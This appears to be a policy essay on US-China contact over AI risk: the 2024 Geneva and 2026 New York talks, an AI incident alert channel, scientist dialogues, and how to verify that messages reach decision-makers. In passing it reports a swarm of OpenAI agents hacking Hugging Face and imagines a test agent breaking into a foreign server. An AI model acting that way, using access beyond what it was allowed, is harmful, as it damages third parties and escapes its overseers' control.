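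The scientists' influence also depended on who was in charge. Velikhov and his colleagues had made similar arguments under Gorbachev's predecessors, with much less effect. Gorbachev already wanted to cut military spending for his own reasons, and the scientists gave him a practical way to do it. Soviet officers knew most about the weapons and the scientists had the foreign contacts, but Gorbachev made the decisions. Chinese scientists who worry about AI catastrophe may likewise have to wait for a leader who wants what they can offer.

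### A general's request

During the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which began in 1969, the Soviet side supplied no figures on its own missiles, so the American delegates used figures from US intelligence. According to John Newhouse's history of the talks, *Cold Dawn* (1973), General Nikolai Ogarkov of the Soviet delegation took an American delegate aside and said there was no reason to tell the delegation's civilians what the Americans knew about Soviet weapons, since this was a matter for the military.

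If the story is true, the Soviet diplomats knew less about their country's missiles than the American negotiators did. The story doesn't show that the army made the decisions, because the Politburo approved the delegation's instructions. It also rests on one private conversation, and a general might guard secrets out of habit even if the civilians already knew them.

The episode still shows how contact can change what people inside a government know. Whenever the Americans cited a figure, they also informed the Soviet diplomats. In the later SALT II talks, the Soviet side supplied figures of its own. Similarly, a Chinese diplomat might learn from an American what a Chinese model can do in a cyberattack, and an American diplomat might learn from a Chinese counterpart that an American company's test agent had broken into a Chinese server.

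### Those who can talk and those who decide

Sheehan finds that the people in the Chinese AI bureaucracy who are best placed to talk to Americans often lack real power, while those with power often lack the experience or the wish to talk to foreigners. The Cyberspace Administration, for example, has power but little practice in discussing technical rules with foreign officials, although it dealt often with American technology companies in the early 2010s, when they still hoped to enter China. The foreign ministry has plenty of practice, and the head of its arms control department now has the title of coordinator for AI affairs, but that department cannot make a company such as Alibaba test a model.

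American visitors to Beijing have the same trouble with the army. Pete Hegseth joined President Trump's trip in May 2026, the first time a defence secretary had accompanied a president to China. He talked to China's defence minister, Dong Jun, at the state banquet but does not appear to have met him separately. *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, suggests this is because the United States has long avoided treating the Chinese defence minister as the right counterpart.

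The Biden administration had tried to reach someone more powerful. In August 2024 its national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, met Zhang Youxia, then a vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission. Zhang was a good choice at the time, but the Party has since expelled him, and the United States has lost that access.

Chinese officials would face a similar choice in Washington. Scientists at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre could explain how a model behaves, but they cannot commit Trump to anything. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent can take a proposal straight to the president, but his department doesn't test models or command troops.

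### From Geneva to New York

The two governments have tried two quite different designs for official talks on AI, one under President Biden and one under Trump.

| | Geneva, May 2024 | New York, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese lead | The foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania | Vice-premier He Lifeng |
| American lead | National Security Council and State Department | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent |
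| Others taking part | Chinese: NDRC, Cyberspace Administration, science and industry ministries, the Party's foreign affairs commission. American: Commerce Department | Trade officials from both countries |
| Main American aim | Discuss extreme risks | Set up alerts about AI incidents |
| Main Chinese aim | Ease controls on chip exports | Not made public |
| Result | Separate summaries and no joint project | A promise of more talks; the leaders agreed on an alert channel that week |

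Singer (2026) argues in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that the Geneva talks failed because the two sides expected different conversations. The Americans brought technical experts, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted chip controls lifted.

That is a slight simplification, since four Chinese bodies that deal with AI policy also attended in a supporting role. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* explains that Beijing seemed to treat the talks as one more way to steady the whole relationship, as it had treated climate talks, whereas Washington wanted a specialist channel on risk. The choice of leader is therefore some evidence of what a government wants from a meeting. The Geneva talks may have helped prepare the leaders' statement on nuclear weapons in Lima six months later, though nobody has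 shown that they did.

The current dialogue began with the Beijing summit of May 2026. On 19 May, China's foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun announced that the two leaders had agreed to government talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The White House had made no formal announcement by then. Trump told Fox News that it was "a little hard" to agree on guardrails while competing, but he also said he wanted some. Bessent spoke of best practices that would keep powerful models away from non-state groups.

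Little more happened in public until 20 September, when Bessent met He in New York. According to ABC News' *Bessent: US proposes AI incident alert system* (2026), Bessent said afterwards that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026) adds that the talks left out chip export controls, which had been the main reason the two sides talked past each other in Geneva. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported the AI talks together with the week's trade consultations.

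Both governments confirmed the dialogue and the incident channel after the Washington summit that week. The Chinese State Council said the next exchange would be in November, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

On 8 October a journalist asked the foreign ministry when the dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. The ministry's spokeswoman, Mao Ning, told him to ask the "competent department", according to the financial news site Wallstreetcn. Her ministry led the Geneva talks, so her answer is decent evidence that another body now runs the talks, but she did not name it. Sheehan had predicted in the spring that He Lifeng would be Bessent's natural counterpart and that the NDRC, which he used to run, would be a logical choice to lead the Chinese delegation. Sheehan also noted that a vice-minister of finance, Liao Min, had reportedly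 helped Bessent set up the talks.

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides next to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's public summary of the dialogue had listed neither topic. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, neither AsiaOne's report of Bessent's interview nor the AI passage in Xinhua's account mentioned a separate session. The New York talks are therefore the only round that both governments have clearly reported. If officials held the November session, they did not publicise it.

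The 2026 design favors access to leaders over technical expertise. He Lifeng is a Politburo member who can put a proposal before Xi, which a department head in the foreign ministry could not easily do. But He and Scott Bessent also handle tariffs and rare earths, so an argument over soybeans could delay a discussion of cyberattacks. They would probably do better to leave the technical work to a group that includes the Cyberspace Administration and the Commerce Department's testers, and to meet only when that group needs a decision.

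### Who would answer an AI alert

The governments have not said publicly who would staff the incident channel, what would count as an incident, or what either side should do after a warning, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted two days before the Shenzhen meeting. It cites Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University is more hopeful. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, quote him as saying the channel needs no strategic trust, only an admission that both countries are vulnerable.

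Lim and Kok also note that companies have no part in the design so far, which is a serious gap because a company will often know about an accident first. In July 2026 a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models. If the target had been in China, a warning would have had to pass from OpenAI to an American official, then to a Chinese official, and then to somebody who could restrain a response.

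Suppose the company reports in time in 70% of cases, Washington passes the report on in 80% of those, somebody in Beijing answers in 60%, and that person reaches a decision-maker in 70%. The warning then works

0.70 × 0.80 × 0.60 × 0.70 = 0.235,

or about 24% of the time. Raising the chance of an answer from 60% to 90% would lift the total only to about 35%. These figures are invented, but a better telephone line would clearly not be enough.

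Earlier crises suggest that Beijing might often leave such a line unanswered. After American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. In April 2001 an American spy plane collided with a Chinese fighter and landed on the island of Hainan, and the American ambassador, Joseph Prueher, waited hours for Chinese officials to return his calls. On the day an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart, Lloyd Austin. Kurt Campbell, who ran Asia policy in the Biden White House, complained in 2021 that the few times Americans had used the hotline, it had rung for hours in an empty room.

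The silence has at least two possible explanations. Officials may not dare to speak before their leaders have settled on a line, which seems likely for the first hours of the 2001 incident. Or the leaders may refuse contact to show displeasure, as they did in 2023, when the defence ministry said that the United States had not created the right atmosphere for a call. Giving the duty officer permission to share basic facts would help in the first case but not in the second. In either case, an unanswered call is weak evidence that China meant to cause the incident.

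Calls between the two militaries have sometimes got through. In October 2020, American intelligence suggested that Chinese officials feared an attack, and General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called General Li Zuocheng to tell him that the United States would not attack. He called again in January 2021, two days after the riot at the US Capitol. But the chairman advises the president and commands no forces, so Milley could only tell Li what he believed Trump intended, not guarantee it, and Li had to judge how well Milley knew Trump's intentions.

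The two militaries may get a better arrangement. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the governments agreed in September to sign a memorandum on military crisis communications. If an AI system controlled by one military damages the other's equipment, officers will need a military line more than the one Bessent negotiated, so the two lines should at least be connected.

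### Experts and companies

Diplomats call talks between officials Track 1, talks between private experts Track 2, and talks that mix the two Track 1.5. The International Dialogues on AI Safety are the best-known Track 2 meetings on extreme risks from AI. Since 2023, they have brought together Western scientists, such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and Chinese scientists, such as Andrew Yao. In Beijing in March 2024, the participants agreed on "red lines" that no AI should cross, including copying or improving itself without human approval and helping to build weapons of mass destruction. In Venice that September, they urged governments to prepare for AI emergencies.

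These meetings have produced shared vocabulary and personal trust, but neither government has made the red lines binding. The Politburo's call for "emergency response" came seven months after the Venice statement, which may have influenced it, but the timing hardly proves that. A joint statement is evidence that some respected scientists in both countries fear the same things, but only an official document or decision that drew on it could show that anyone in power had listened.

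Technical work may spread further between the two countries because the other side can check it. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has built its own tests for extreme risks, and Singer reports that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called the results similar to his company's. A Chinese official who distrusts American warnings can look at a Chinese laboratory's figures instead. Sheehan thinks that for now the most important safety measures will be those each country takes at home, and that contact helps mainly by spreading good testing methods.

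Some methods are safer to share than others. Singer would let the two sides discuss how to organise "red teams", groups that try to make a model misbehave, but not the prompts that draw out sensitive data or the biological knowledge used in some tests. In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), Ben Bucknall, Saad Siddiqui and colleagues find that shared protocols and ways to verify promises about AI may be suitable areas for cooperation. Kyle Chan of Brookings, quoted in EconoTimes, also expects any cooperation to begin with small exchanges of non-sensitive information.

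Companies could exchange warnings faster than governments. In early September 2026, Reuters reported that American officials wanted to discuss cooperating to monitor AI-directed cyberattacks, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US, China Gear Up For Mid-September AI Safety Talks* (2026). The officials had also raised the idea of asking American and Chinese laboratories to "police themselves" and share information, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US, China to discuss AI safety risks, cooperation on cyberattacks*.

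The timing was poor because on 8 September three US agencies had accused six Chinese firms, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, of "malicious campaigns" to copy the abilities of American models by collecting their output. China called the charge groundless. Later that month, the two governments announced the dialogue and the alert channel in sentences that did not mention companies.

A 2021 case shows both the promise and the limits of such a channel. An engineer at Alibaba found a dangerous flaw in Log4j, software that runs on servers worldwide, and reported it to the American foundation that maintains the code. The foundation could then fix it. The next month, Chinese media reported that the industry ministry had suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business for six months because the company had not told the ministry promptly. Chinese rules require companies to report flaws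 in their own products to the ministry within two days.

An American company that warns Alibaba about a flaw in an Alibaba product should therefore assume that the Chinese state will soon know. Chinese companies have reason to be similarly cautious, because American agencies can keep flaws secret and use them for spying. Companies could more safely start by sharing warnings about criminal attacks already under way, since the attackers know the method and the victims need to know it. Leading Chinese engineers also need approval to travel abroad, which gives officials a say over who can build such contacts in person.

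### When contact misleads or does harm

A government can choose whom foreigners meet. Suppose one in five senior officials in a country fears losing control of AI. If visitors met five at random, the chance that all five shared the fear would be 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. If the government picked the five for a safety conference, all of them might share it every time. Five worried officials at a conference therefore reveal very little about opinion in the rest of the government. The Allied governments made a similar mistake about Japan in 1918, when they relied on its foreign minister.

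Officially approved contacts can still be useful, though often more for sending a message than for learning what a government thinks. The Soviet authorities approved the scientists who went to Pugwash, and Velikhov held a senior official post. That made him a doubtful guide to what Soviet generals thought, but a good person to carry an idea to Gorbachev.

Contact can also hurt the people involved. Trump later accused Milley of treason over his calls to Li, though Milley testified that the defence secretary's office had known about them. In January 2025 Hegseth took away Milley's security detail and suspended his clearance. The calls were only one of Trump's grievances against him, but any American officer thinking of reassuring a Chinese counterpart will remember the case. A Chinese official has even less protection if a rival accuses him of serving foreigners, so an American senator who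 publicly praises him as a "moderate" may end his usefulness.

Arguments that win support for talks in one capital can damage them in the other. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former American officials defended the dialogue because it would give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. That is a sensible answer to American critics, but a Chinese security official could quote it to argue, with some justification, that the talks are a way to collect intelligence.

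Contacts with one faction may also look like an attempt to split the government. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero has advised Xi's team to work on the friendly parts of the Trump administration. If Beijing did this openly, American hawks would have a reason to distrust Bessent. Telling both leaders that a channel exists is safer, even if specialists do the talking. This gives up some secrecy, but a contact who already has permission to talk is harder to accuse of disloyalty.

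### Choosing a counterpart and checking the message

The table matches topics to bodies. Sheehan suggests the Chinese counterparts for the first four, and the rest follows from what each body controls.

| Topic | Counterpart in Beijing | Counterpart in Washington | What these bodies cannot settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing models before release | Cyberspace Administration and its technical bodies | Commerce Department's AI testing centre | Tests of secret military models |
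| AI policy as a whole | NDRC | White House staff | Anything that needs a new law |
| Where the science is heading | Science ministry | White House science office | Rules for companies |
| International rules | Foreign ministry's arms control department | State Department | Limits on training at home |
| AI in weapons | Central Military Commission | Defense Department | What civilian firms build |
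| Chip exports and imports | NDRC; commerce and industry ministries | Commerce Department; Treasury | Whether the leaders will overrule them |

The American government cannot simply choose its Chinese counterparts, and the reverse is also true. Each side can still ask for the right people, and refuse to treat a meeting with the wrong ones as progress. Someone planning a contact could go through five steps:

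1. **Name the decision** that the message should influence, and the person who controls it. "Make China safer" is too vague, while "persuade the Cyberspace Administration to test models for help with cyberattacks" is specific enough.
2. **Find an expert and a carrier.** The expert has to understand the message, and the carrier has to be able to put it before the decision-maker. In 1986 Velikhov was both, but this is rare.
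3. **Use a second route.** If Bessent sends a proposal through He, the American embassy can give the foreign ministry the same text. Different replies would suggest that the two Chinese bodies have not consulted each other.
4. **Ask for something the contact cannot supply alone**, such as a correction to a technical detail or a named official for the next meeting.
5. **Watch for action by another body**, such as a new test or a changed order.

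A contact's assurance that he has passed a message on is weak evidence that he has. If he would say so 95% of the time when it was true and 80% of the time when it was false, the likelihood ratio is about 1.2. A reply containing a detail that only the Central Military Commission would know is much stronger evidence. If such a reply comes 40% of the time when the message has reached the commission and 2% of the time when it has not, the ratio is 20. These percentages are also invented. Silence is weak evidence either way, because a leader may read a proposal and decide to ignore it.

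The two governments could test the incident channel by sending a practice alert when it is three in the morning in the other capital. They could record how long the duty officer took to answer and whether an official with the power to act called back. The test could reveal faults while there was still time to fix them, but a good result wouldn't guarantee an answer in a crisis, when leaders may want silence.
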